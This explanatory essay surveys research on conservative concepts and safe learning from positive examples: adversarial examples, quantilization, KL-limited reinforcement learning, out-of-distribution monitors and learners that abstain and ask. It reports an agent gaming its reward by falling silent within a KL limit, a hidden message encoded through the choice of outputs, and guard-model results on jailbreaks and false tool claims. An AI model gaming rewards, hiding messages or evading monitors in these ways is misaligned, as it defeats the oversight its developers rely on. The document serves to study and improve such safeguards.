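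*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measured how broad a classifier's categories are. One of the networks, which sorts small photographs into ten classes such as cats and trucks, classified 94.78 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

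To find out what else this network accepted, Salvatore and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network classified the picture as, say, a cat with more than 90 percent confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated that the resulting pictures, each made up of 3,072 numbers, varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in about 10. Most of the accepted pictures still looked like noise to people. Since the procedure stops as soon as the network reaches that confidence, almost any patch of noise must be close to a picture that the network classifies as a cat. The network's rule is accurate on ordinary photographs but also accepts a vast range of other pictures.

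Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had narrower categories. The most resistant ones accepted pictures that varied in about 250 directions, and in a few of their narrowest classes the pictures began to look like real horses, dogs and deer. Training against attacks seems to make the boundary more conservative, as the Arbital reader suggested, but the networks' categories remain far broader than the human ones.

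It also makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 attack-resistant classifiers with the best ordinary ones on the same ten classes. The most resistant classified 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier. Attacks still lowered the most resistant classifier's accuracy to 75.28 percent.

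A classifier can resist small changes to an image and still draw its boundaries in different places than people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two attack-resistant classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, while the other participants' majority choice matched them about 85 percent of the time.

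The average of about 50 percent follows from the design, because whenever two classifiers choose different labels from a pair, exactly one of them matches the person's choice. None of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the others, which is more informative. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 attack-resistant classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

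*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* connects these failures to Goodman's riddle of induction. Networks may rely on patterns that predict the labels but make no sense to people, much as "grue" fits every emerald observed so far. The networks' labels rarely differ from people's on ordinary photographs, but an attacker's search can find pictures where they do.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about the same classifiers. Although they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike their training data. A classifier of cat pictures, for example, doesn't have to match human judgment in every case. This is a fair point about a classifier that sorts whatever pictures it is given. It is much less reassuring about a system that makes things to satisfy a classifier, because that system looks for whatever the classifier will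 accept, as an attacker would. Taylor and colleagues describe the naive approach as training a classifier and then building whatever it most confidently accepts.

### Does a narrower rule escape?

A conservative concept reduces the risk of these failures, by an amount that depends on their cause. It doesn't help when the learner lacks the necessary words, because the learner measures narrowness in the vocabulary it has. If no term in that vocabulary distinguishes botulinum toxin from beans, even the narrowest rule will treat them alike. It also doesn't help when the learner works from photographs and the safe burrito looks exactly like the poisoned one.

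A narrower rule can help a great deal against search. Suppose it keeps only 1,000 of the million designs, regardless of whether they are dangerous. There is then a 99 percent chance that all ten dangerous designs are gone, in which case even the cheapest remaining design is safe. But if one of the ten remains, it is still the cheapest, and the system will choose it. A random pick would also be riskier than before, since one design in 1,000 would be dangerous instead of one in 100,000. The safety of a thorough search depends on whether any dangerous designs remain, however small their share.

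Physical objects also have far more than a million possible designs. With 10²⁰ designs and the same share of dangerous ones, a rule that kept one design in 1,000 would leave about a trillion dangerous designs. At that scale, narrowing the category helps only if the rule excludes designs for reasons connected with danger.

Suppose the rule does track relevant features, by keeping each of twenty measurements within the range found in the five example burritos. This removes the most extreme values that Russell warned about. But the cheapest burrito may have the least cooking, acidity and salt that the rule allows. Each of these values came from a safe burrito, though perhaps not the same one, and together they might let bacteria grow. If the measurements vary independently, the chance that any one of the five examples had the lowest value on all twenty is about 1 in 19 trillion. A search for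 the cheapest burrito can therefore find a combination quite unlike any of the examples while staying within the permitted ranges.

Yudkowsky conceded on the Arbital page that a fairly simple, conservative concept might still include dangerous instances, which a powerful enough search could find. If people relied on conservatism to prevent disasters, it would have to withstand such a search. He thought its central idea might be simple enough to have no loopholes.

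Yudkowsky suggested two ways to strengthen the rule. One is to refer unusual cases to the user before the system acts. The other is to define conservatism so that it automatically excludes any instance that stands out in whatever respect the search was optimising. This would exclude the cheapest of a million burritos, because its price makes it exceptional. But Yudkowsky also saw a problem with this definition. Anything the system plans to make is already special because the system planned it, so a definition that counted this as exceptional would exclude every burrito the system could choose.

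## Can a system be kept close to the examples it was shown?

A narrower rule can still allow a few dangerous designs that a thorough search could find. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor suggested limiting how far the system's output may differ from what ordinary cooking produces, instead of using a rule. This method needs no negative examples.

### Bits of unnaturalness

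The system uses the example burritos to learn b, a probability distribution over the burritos that ordinary cooking might produce. Taylor assumes unlimited computing power for this step in order to focus on how the system should use b. The system makes its own burrito by drawing at random from a distribution f. If f equals b, the result should be much like an ordinary burrito.

Often f has to differ from b, because the nanofactory can print only some burritos or because the users want only good ones. Drawing from b and discarding everything outside the feasible set can be unsafe, because b gives every burrito a nonzero probability, even one full of hostile nanomachines. If the factory could print only burritos of that kind, the system would be certain to produce one.

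Taylor therefore measures the bits of unnaturalness of f:

k = log₂ of the largest value of f(x)/b(x), over all burritos x

If k is 3, no burrito is more than 8 times as probable under f as under ordinary cooking. This limits the expected harm. Let c(x) be the cost of burrito x, which can be any number that isn't negative. By definition, f(x) ≤ 2ᵏ × b(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all burritos gives:

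Σ f(x)c(x) ≤ 2ᵏ × Σ b(x)c(x)

The left side is the expected cost of drawing from f, so it is at most 2ᵏ times the expected cost of an ordinary burrito. The proof works for every cost function, so it covers poisons nobody has thought of, provided ordinary kitchens rarely produce them. This rarity limits the risk here, but it was a weakness under the size principle, because excluding botulinum toxin hardly made a rule any smaller. If one kitchen burrito in a billion contains the toxin, a system with 10 bits of unnaturalness produces a toxic burrito at most about once in a million.

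Suppose the feasible burritos have a total probability of 1/1024 under b. Discarding the others makes each feasible one 1,024 times as probable, so f has 10 bits. If their total probability is one in a million, f has about 20 bits. Whether a one-in-a-million burrito is likely to be dangerous depends on how rare the danger is, though Taylor thought it unlikely. At 20 bits, a toxin that turns up in one kitchen burrito in a billion could turn up in one in a thousand.

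### Picking at random from the best 1 percent

Taylor applied the same idea to actions in general and called it quantilization, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarises in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, then picks one at random from the top 1 percent, weighted by b. Each action in that group becomes 100 times as probable as under b, and every other action becomes impossible. The largest ratio is therefore 100, or 6.6 bits, and the expected harm is at most 100 times that of an ordinary action drawn from b.

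In the burrito example, the ten cheapest of the million designs are dangerous. A quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 cheapest, so its chance of picking a dangerous one is 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a random pick from all the designs. The quantilizer's risk could not be higher, wherever the ten dangerous designs fell in the price ranking.

*explained simply quantilizers* recommends drawing 100 designs at random and making the cheapest, as a simpler method that is nearly as good. The risk is almost the same, but the chosen design is slightly worse on average, about 1 percent from the top of the ranking instead of half a percent.

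Taylor's main theorem, as the same discussion explains it, is that if people know nothing about the true cost except that ordinary actions have a limited cost on average, they can't do better than to quantilize. To see why, suppose they will accept at most 100 times the ordinary cost. If f made any design more than 100 times as probable as b does, the average cost would exceed the limit if only that design were costly. The most useful f within the limit makes the best design 100 times as probable as b does, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which happens at the end of the top 1 percent.

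A quantilizer's safety and usefulness therefore both depend on b. Taylor and colleagues say the main problem with quantilizers is that a random action from b has to be safe, while a random action from its top 1 percent has to accomplish the task. For example, if nobody has ever cured a disease by ordinary means, the top 1 percent of ordinary actions won't cure it.

Common mistakes also cause trouble. *when to use quantilization* assumes that teachers may leave some failures out of the system's goal, but not failures they often commit themselves. Suppose one in 200 burritos made in a kitchen is undercooked, the undercooked ones are the quickest to make, and the users ask only for speed. Half of the quickest 1 percent are then undercooked.

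It is also unclear how to train a quantilizer in practice. A proponent of a related idea, risk-averse AI, called this an open problem in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

### Many burritos, and new ways of making them

When a system draws m burritos independently from f, the ratios multiply, so the batch has m × k bits of unnaturalness. At 10 bits each, a hundred burritos have 1,000 bits, and a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is too large to be a useful limit. This matters for harms that depend on the batch as a whole, but not for poisoning, because the expected number of poisoned burritos is still at most 1,024 times the number in an ordinary batch.

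Taylor gives the example of a hidden message. Suppose ordinary cooking produces a million distinguishable kinds of burrito equally often, and f produces only half of those kinds. Then f has one bit of unnaturalness, and every burrito it makes is of an ordinary kind. But there are nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose the half, so the choice could encode about 125,000 characters of text, which someone could read by analysing several million burritos.

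Taylor's tentative remedy is to limit how unnatural the choice of f itself may be. The baseline is then picking a kitchen at random and ordering from it repeatedly. If the choice of f has at most K bits of unnaturalness relative to choosing a kitchen, the whole sequence of burritos has at most K bits, however long it gets. Someone still has to specify a natural distribution over kitchens, which is harder to learn from examples than a distribution over burritos.

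The bound also limits only expected harm and ignores lost benefits. A single burrito could change the course of history by delaying one person on the way to a meeting. Suppose half of all burritos do 100 units of good this way and the other half do 100 units of harm, so the average is zero. One bit of unnaturalness is enough to remove the good half. Expected harm then only doubles, from 50 to 100, which the bound allows, but the average outcome falls from zero to −100. Taylor hoped that some limit on a system's ability to predict such effects would prevent this. A commenter proposed checking for it by comparing the system's forecasts with and without each burrito. If the forecasts differ greatly for every burrito, the system can exploit these effects. If they differ greatly for only a few, those few are the ones to worry about.

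A limit on unnaturalness can also be too strict, so that the system refuses to make harmless burritos. Any new way of making burritos produces ones that were improbable before, and most of them are harmless. Suppose a machine's burritos always fall in the lower half of the natural range on 40 independent details, such as the thickness of the tortilla. These burritos have 40 bits of unnaturalness, so the bound allows them to do up to a trillion times the ordinary harm. A system with a limit of 10 bits would refuse to make them.

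Taylor had no clear solution, because the system would need some way to tell which departures are safe. A more promising idea from the comments was to represent b as a program that generates burritos, and define f by a short edit to that program. "Use a thinner tortilla" is a short edit even if it changes every burrito, whereas a design for hostile nanomachines presumably takes a long one. Taylor thought this worth exploring, but whether an edit is short again depends on the choice of vocabulary.

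### The radioactive burrito

*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017), describes a case in which the measure seems to favour tampering. A distant burst of gamma rays raises the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, throughout the food chain. All the example burritos come from this period, so the system learns that burritos have a high level of carbon-14. By the time it has to make its own, the level has fallen, so no burrito it can make fits b, and the unnaturalness of the feasible set is infinite.

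The users then try to help by giving the system more options. Some of the example burritos had bits of tin foil in them, so b allows for some metal. The system can now fill its burritos with tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon until the proportion of carbon-14 is right. These burritos have some probability under b, so adding them to the feasible set makes the set more natural by Taylor's measure.

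Taylor asked whether such burritos wouldn't be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no nanomachines. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that b allows them while ruling out every normal burrito. He added that he should perhaps have chosen a better example.

Taylor's reply is enough for this case if the limit is fixed. Suppose b gives the tampered burritos a total probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. Adding them reduces the unnaturalness from infinity to 40 bits, which is still far above a limit of 10 bits, so the system makes nothing. The danger comes from users who respond to a refusal by raising the limit or adding options until something passes.

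Armstrong's broader point holds even though his example is weak. If the examples share an accidental feature, honest cooking may be unable to reproduce it, while a clever enough system can. A narrow rule learned from five burritos baked in a lead-glazed dish has the same flaw.

### Staying close to an imitation

Taylor's bound compares the system with b, which is only the system's estimate of what kitchens do. Suppose real kitchens never add a certain poison, but after five examples the system still estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that they do. If the limit is 10 bits of unnaturalness, the system could then add the poison every time without exceeding it.

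Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied this problem for a limit already in use. When developers train language models to earn rewards, they usually penalise departures from a base model trained to predict human text. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of f(x)/b(x) over the system's outputs instead of taking its largest value.

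Their main theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that favours short programs. For every theory of how people behave, there is a slightly longer one that agrees with it until some unprecedented event, then switches to whatever earns the most reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the longer theory remains at least 2⁻³⁰ times as probable as the shorter one. An agent that waits for the event can therefore follow the reward-seeking theory while diverging from the imitator by only about 30 bits in total. The longer theory has the same structure as the grue-like rule "safe if a person made it, poisoned if the machine did". More data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before become scarce extremely slowly.

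Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations, with the language model Mixtral as both the student and the base model. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a KL limit of 20 nats per conversation, or about 29 bits, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent still used most of the allowed divergence to move towards silence, and another language model judged the untrained teacher better in 85 percent of comparisons. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real conversation in 22,000 goes like this, though the 10-nat limit would require roughly that frequency if the base model matched real conversations.

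The experiment shows an agent using a simple habit, silence, that its base model had not ruled out. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward.

The proposed repair is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible theories of how the trusted people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those theories gives it. If three theories put the chance of the poison at one in a thousand, one in a million and zero, the imitator uses zero. As long as the true theory is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real people would, so the limit holds relative to them. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute this efficiently for a large model, even approximately.

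### Lookalikes and invented negatives

Taylor and colleagues considered several existing machine learning methods. In generative adversarial training, one network makes objects and another, the critic, tries to tell them from the real examples. The first network improves until the critic can't tell the difference. But telling things apart is often easier than making them. If a system that makes screwdrivers doesn't have paint in the exact shades used on the examples, a good critic will reject everything it makes. A weak critic will accept objects it should reject. In a related case, a critic that can judge grammar but not content would train a system to write grammatical answers rather than correct ones.

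The maker could instead match the examples only on their most important features, which another network would extract. That network may have its own adversarial examples, strange objects whose extracted features match those of a screwdriver.

*Open-Category Classification* starts from Yudkowsky's burrito example and proposes training a classifier with a penalty on the share of all possible inputs that its categories cover. Combined with the usual penalty on complexity, this is nearly the definition of a conservative concept, but the share can be hard to measure. For a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple tests, a program can calculate it exactly by counting the inputs that reach each endpoint. For a neural network that classifies photographs, there are too many possible inputs to count, and random ones are almost all noise. The post suggests measuring volume in a compressed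 space with fewer dimensions, but reports no experiments. If the penalty is too heavy, training could also favor a classifier that rejects everything, which covers no volume.

Another approach is to invent the missing negative examples. According to *Open-Category Classification*, Yu and colleagues (2017) had moderate success using artificial examples to train classifiers to separate familiar data from unfamiliar data. But negatives chosen in advance can miss unfamiliar things that resemble the familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third category, "anything else", that contained cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third category, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. A burrito-maker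 that had learned "anything else" from chairs and bricks would have the same trouble with a poisoned burrito, which is closer to a safe burrito than to a chair.

### How well do detectors recognise the unfamiliar?

A system could also generate outputs without restriction and pass each one to a detector that rejects unfamiliar things. Researchers call this detection step anomaly detection, or out-of-distribution detection when it tests whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Most detectors score an input by its distance from the training data in a network's internal representation, by the network's confidence, or by the input's estimated probability.

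Distance from the training examples can reveal an unfamiliar input only if the network represents the relevant difference. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish cats, airplanes and trucks, then used distance to detect dogs. The detector ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random picture of the trained types 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nothing in the training had required the network to tell dogs from cats. Larger networks trained on more data did better, but even the largest represented some unfamiliar pictures in a way that made them indistinguishable from familiar ones, so no detector using that representation could have caught them all. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance methods in general easily detect inputs far from the training data but often miss near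 ones. They could therefore miss a poisoned burrito, because it closely resembles a safe one.

A less obvious flaw of estimated probability is that a worse model of the familiar examples can be better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same probability, although unfamiliar numbers are almost never as low as −2. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar number, it rates the unfamiliar one as less probable 86 percent of the time. A model that wrongly places the familiar numbers far to the left, and so always rates larger numbers as less probable, gets 92 percent. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes results showing that no detector can learn the task in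 general without some assumption about how unfamiliar inputs relate to familiar ones.

The important quantity is an input's probability under the unfamiliar source relative to its probability under the familiar one, but an ordinary detector has only the latter. Taylor's measure is a ratio, and the system can calculate f because it proposed the burrito itself. Using a ratio also removes the preference for frozen crystalline burritos, which have a high probability individually but not an unusually high ratio. The system still needs accurate values of b for rare burritos, for which it has the least data.

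Recent results on text are mixed. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (*Trust The Typical*, 2026) trained a detector on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. When they set it to catch 95 percent of the harmful prompts in a collection about computer code, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of safe prompts. It did equally well on a collection about human resources, but on XSTest, one of six collections of attacks, it flagged more than 80 percent of safe prompts. Most older distance methods flagged over 90 percent of safe prompts on nearly every collection.

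The good results may partly reflect a difference in subject between the safe and harmful prompts. The safe prompts came from a general collection and the harmful ones from the specialised collections, so a detector that flagged any prompt about human resources would also have scored well.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of false alarm in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a conversation with an AI is safe, on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour. They then added two detectors, one based on distance and one on how surprising the words are. They set each version to flag 1 percent of familiar safe conversations.

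| Conversations | Flagged by guard model alone | Flagged with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into misbehaving) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| False claims about using software tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of all seven kinds | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 97.8% |

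The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with false claims about tools. Feng and colleagues explain that such a lie contains only a few unusual words, so averaging over the whole conversation hides it.

The Swahili row shows Taylor's paralysis in practice. The distance detector and the guard model together flagged 98.4 percent of these harmless conversations, mostly because of the distance detector. After Feng and colleagues added just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the figure fell to 7.6 percent, and the detector still caught as much misbehaviour as before. It is encouraging that so few examples were enough, but somebody has to notice each new kind of harmless input and confirm that it is harmless.

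### Plans made of familiar steps

Even a normal burrito can come from a dangerous process. Yudkowsky therefore extended conservatism from the things a system makes to the way it makes them. A conservative planner prefers buying and cooking ingredients to building nanomachines, because people usually make burritos by cooking. In another of his examples, a system watches human players run around in a video game and then has to design a character that moves a box across a room. The plan is conservative if the character stays on the ground as the players did, even though it could fly.

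The rule is useful partly because other safeguards may have gaps. Yudkowsky imagines a system that, because of a loophole in its limit on side effects, plans to turn all the matter it can reach into pink cars. This plan needs steps that nobody has ever taken, such as taking stars apart for material, so a conservative planner would avoid them by default. If an unfamiliar step is the best option, the system can ask the user to approve it.

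Restricting a system to familiar steps also avoids the need to list forbidden technologies. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that "don't make any nanotech" is hard to specify without examples, and that a creative system could find similar technologies that nobody thought to forbid. MIRI makes the same point about quantilizers. Reducing cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness first is a bizarre strategy by ordinary standards, and so is handing the job to another machine that maximises without restraint. Both strategies have a low probability under b, whatever the goal is.

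Cooking has another advantage over printing. A system that buys beans and tortillas at a shop and follows a common recipe relies on the real process that made ordinary burritos safe, including food inspection, as well as its own estimate b. That process also limits contaminants the system cannot describe.

The protection weakens as the system optimises its choices within the process. If a plan has a hundred steps and the system picks each independently from the best tenth of ordinary choices, each step has 3.3 bits of unnaturalness and the whole plan has 332. Even if every step is familiar, the cheapest permitted choices could combine into a burrito that makes somebody ill.

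## Can a system stop and ask where its examples leave the answer open?

Yudkowsky's conservative planner refers unfamiliar steps to its user. To do this reliably, a system has to recognise which cases its examples leave undecided. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning, called KWIK, that requires this ability. The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far. It answers when all of those rules give the same answer, and otherwise replies "I don't know" and receives the correct label. The whole run fails if the learner gives a single wrong answer.

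If the learner starts with a list of N candidate rules, it asks at most N − 1 questions. It asks only when the remaining rules disagree about a case, so each label rules out at least one of them, and it stops asking when one rule is left. This limit holds even if an adversary chooses the cases.

Li and colleagues illustrate the reduction in questions with a bar where one regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. Ten regulars can form 1,024 groups, so a learner that memorised the outcome for each group could need 1,024 questions. But there are only 90 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, so a learner that knows this rule but not who plays each role needs at most 89.

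### Answering only where all four rules agree

The learner needs at most three questions to decide among the four rules from the number game. The table shows how it responds to some numbers after seeing the seven original labels.

| Number | All odd numbers | Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Primes from 3 to 19 | Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | no | no | no | Answers "no" |
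| 7 | yes | yes | yes | no | Asks |
| 9 | yes | yes | no | no | Asks |
| 21 | yes | no | no | no | Asks |

The exact list contains only numbers the learner has already seen, so while it remains a candidate, the learner can't admit anything new without asking. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's terms, the closure contains nothing new.

If the user says that 7 belongs, that rules out the list, and the learner can accept 11 and 17 without asking. This works only because the candidate rules include just one list. A learner that considers any list would switch to "only 3, 5, 7, 13 and 19" and ask about 11 too. If the rule may be any set of numbers from 1 to 100, the learner has to ask about all 93 unlabelled numbers.

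If the designers drop the list as too complex, the learner admits 7, 11 and 17 without asking, because the other three rules all admit the primes from 3 to 19. It still asks about 9, 15 and 21. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a conservative concept, with questions at the edges, but it depends on the designers' judgement about which rules are too complex.

With the illustrative description lengths from earlier, a limit of 20 bits removes the list, which takes 21.9 bits, but keeps "primes from 3 to 19", which takes 17.3. A limit of 16 bits removes both. Both remaining rules include 9 and 15, so the learner admits those numbers without asking, which is wrong if the user meant primes. The learner can't tell from the seven labels which limit is better.

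Adding another simple rule can fix this. "All prime numbers" takes only 5 bits and excludes 9 and 15, so with this rule on the list the learner again admits only 7, 11 and 17. The items that satisfy several broad, simple rules can form a narrow category, even when that category's own description would be over the limit. However, the learner now has to ask about 2, which it previously rejected.

The burrito-maker will ask before using ricin if any of its candidate rules excludes ricin, even if that rule isn't the simplest or most probable. It will also ask about fish if a candidate rule excludes fish. But if no candidate rule excludes lead, it may serve a burrito that contains lead without asking.

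### The price of never being wrong

A learner can need to ask far more questions than the number game suggests. Suppose the example burritos share 20 features, any of which might be required. An adversary presents burritos that each lack ten of the 20, never the same ten twice, and the user rejects every one. The learner still can't predict the next answer, because the ten features the next burrito has might be exactly the required ones. Every earlier burrito lacked at least one of those ten, so the rejections don't rule this out. There are 184,756 ways to leave out ten of 20 features, and the learner may have to ask about them all.

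Li and colleagues compare this with a learner that rejects an item whenever it is unsure. With n features it makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 21 here, and every mistake rejects something that belongs. Rejecting is therefore much less of a burden than asking, if the users can tolerate losing a few good burritos. However, somebody has to tell the learner when it has rejected a good one, or it will keep making the same mistake.

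Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied learners that may make some mistakes in order to ask fewer questions. Suppose a learner has a million candidate rules and is allowed one mistake. It asks only when at least 1,000 rules support each possible answer, so every question eliminates at least 1,000 rules and there are fewer than 1,000 such questions. Otherwise it gives the answer that most rules support. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and fewer than 1,000 further questions will identify the right one. Allowing one mistake therefore cuts the worst case from 999,999 questions to under 2,000, but that mistake could be dangerous, such as judging a poisoned burrito safe to eat.

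For some categories, an adversary can keep the learner asking questions forever. Suppose the category is a range of temperatures, and the learner knows that 60 degrees belongs and 80 does not. The adversary can present 70, then 65, then 62.5 and so on, and the user can say "no" each time. Every new temperature lies between a known member and a known non-member, so the learner always has to ask. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, notes that abstention isn't enough to learn even intervals on a line when an adversary chooses every case.

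### When the correct rule is missing

KWIK's guarantee also requires the correct rule to be among the candidates. If the user meant "primes from 3 to 19 except 7", a learner that had dropped the exact list from its candidates would admit 7 without asking. It receives labels only for the cases it asks about, so it might never discover the error. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the same principle of agreement to translating sentences into logical formulas, and its guarantee of perfect precision has the same condition.

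In 2016, Taylor and colleagues reported that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple families, such as short lists of rules or linear rules with few variables. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) dropped the requirement that one of the candidates be correct, and found that learning could become much slower even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, without this requirement the number of labels can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules.

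Results from 2026 improve on this by allowing some mistakes. In their model, ordinary cases arrive at random, but an adversary can insert any number of other cases without revealing which they are. Abstaining is penalized only on the ordinary cases.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, assume that a correct rule is available. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases, they prove these limits for T cases:

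mistakes ≤ d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

average needless abstentions ≤ 2T/β

The designers choose β. d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination, which is 2 for ranges. If T and β are both a million, a learner of ranges makes at most 96 mistakes and abstains needlessly at most twice on average.

A learner that doesn't know the distribution makes about Tᵅ mistakes and d × T¹⁻ᵅ needless abstentions, where α is between 0 and 1. No learner can do better on every family of rules. Ignoring constant factors, a learner of ranges would make about 1,000 mistakes and 2,000 needless abstentions in a million cases. Reducing the mistakes to about 32 would raise the needless abstentions to about 63,000. The best earlier general method, from *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), made around 32,000 mistakes when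 the two kinds of error were balanced. Knowing what ordinary kitchens produce is therefore very valuable to a system that can ask. Taylor's limit on unnaturalness also relies on this knowledge.

Montasser's method doesn't need a correct candidate rule. It pairs narrow rules with broad ones and abstains where the two rules in a pair disagree. For example, the pair "primes from 3 to 19" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" would abstain on 9 and 15. The learner keeps many pairs and relies less on a pair each time that pair gives a wrong answer. Over a million cases, it can limit both the needless abstentions and the mistakes beyond those of the best single rule to around 10,000, apart from factors that depend on the family of rules. The result covers some neural networks, so learning isn't always hopelessly slow when no candidate rule is correct. But if the best available rule accepts lead, the learner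 may accept it too.

Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, study a learner that must produce a rule with no false positives that still covers nearly all the members likely to turn up. The learner sees random positive examples and may ask whether any other item is a member. The paper proves that being able to ask makes more categories learnable, including those bounded by a flat surface in two or more dimensions.

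Asking still fails in one very simple case. Suppose the category is either everything in an infinite domain or everything except one item. However many items the learner asks about, if every answer is "yes", any item it hasn't asked about could still be the exception. A burrito-maker looking for a single fatal recipe among infinitely many has the same problem.

### When a mistake is irreparable

Li and colleagues designed KWIK partly for learners that explore. In one example, a learner chooses between three routes and sees the cost of a road section only when it uses it. A learner that guesses the other costs may keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover one that costs 12. A KWIK learner detects that its observations don't determine the second route's cost, so it tries that route. A burrito-maker should ask instead, because trying an unknown ingredient could kill someone.

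Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse a system that can ask a mentor for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of avoiding it altogether. If the probability is 99.9 percent at each step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37 percent. They prove that, in general, a system that doesn't ask constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

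They also give conditions under which a system can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a family that standard methods can learn, and advice about one situation must remain nearly as safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to systems whose actions permanently change the situations they face later. For burritos, a useful measure of similarity would have to rate a burrito with a trace of botulinum toxin as very different from the same burrito without it.

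### Asking about the right difference

A system can ask many questions and still miss the important one. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses an old story about a network trained to find tanks in photographs of a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect brightness. The story may be a fable, but Taylor and colleagues report a similar incident from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's laboratory. A classifier identified insects by the size of the bubbles on their microscope slides, because the laboratory had prepared the slides for each kind of insect on a different day.

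A system that has learned to identify tanks by brightness might ask about meaningless images of medium brightness. The user would say that they don't show tanks, and the system would conclude that only very bright images do. It would then have a more precise boundary, but for the wrong category. *Reliable prediction* describes a related problem in active learning, where the learner chooses its own questions and may ask about weird cases instead of informative ones.

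Arbital suggests looking for a substantially different rule that also fits the examples, for instance by preventing the learner from using the one it has already found. Another suggestion is to generate random members of the learned category and check whether anything distinguishes them from the real positive examples. If a learner meant to recognize tanks had learned to recognize bright images instead, random bright images would contain no tanks, which should reveal that the real examples have something else in common.

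In a comment on Arbital, Christiano thought a moderately sophisticated system could already infer what was going on by predicting what a person would say about each of the competing classifications. He saw the problem as whether the system would be motivated to ask when people wanted it to. A reply pointed out that a system can't rely on this while it is still learning what a user is or wants.

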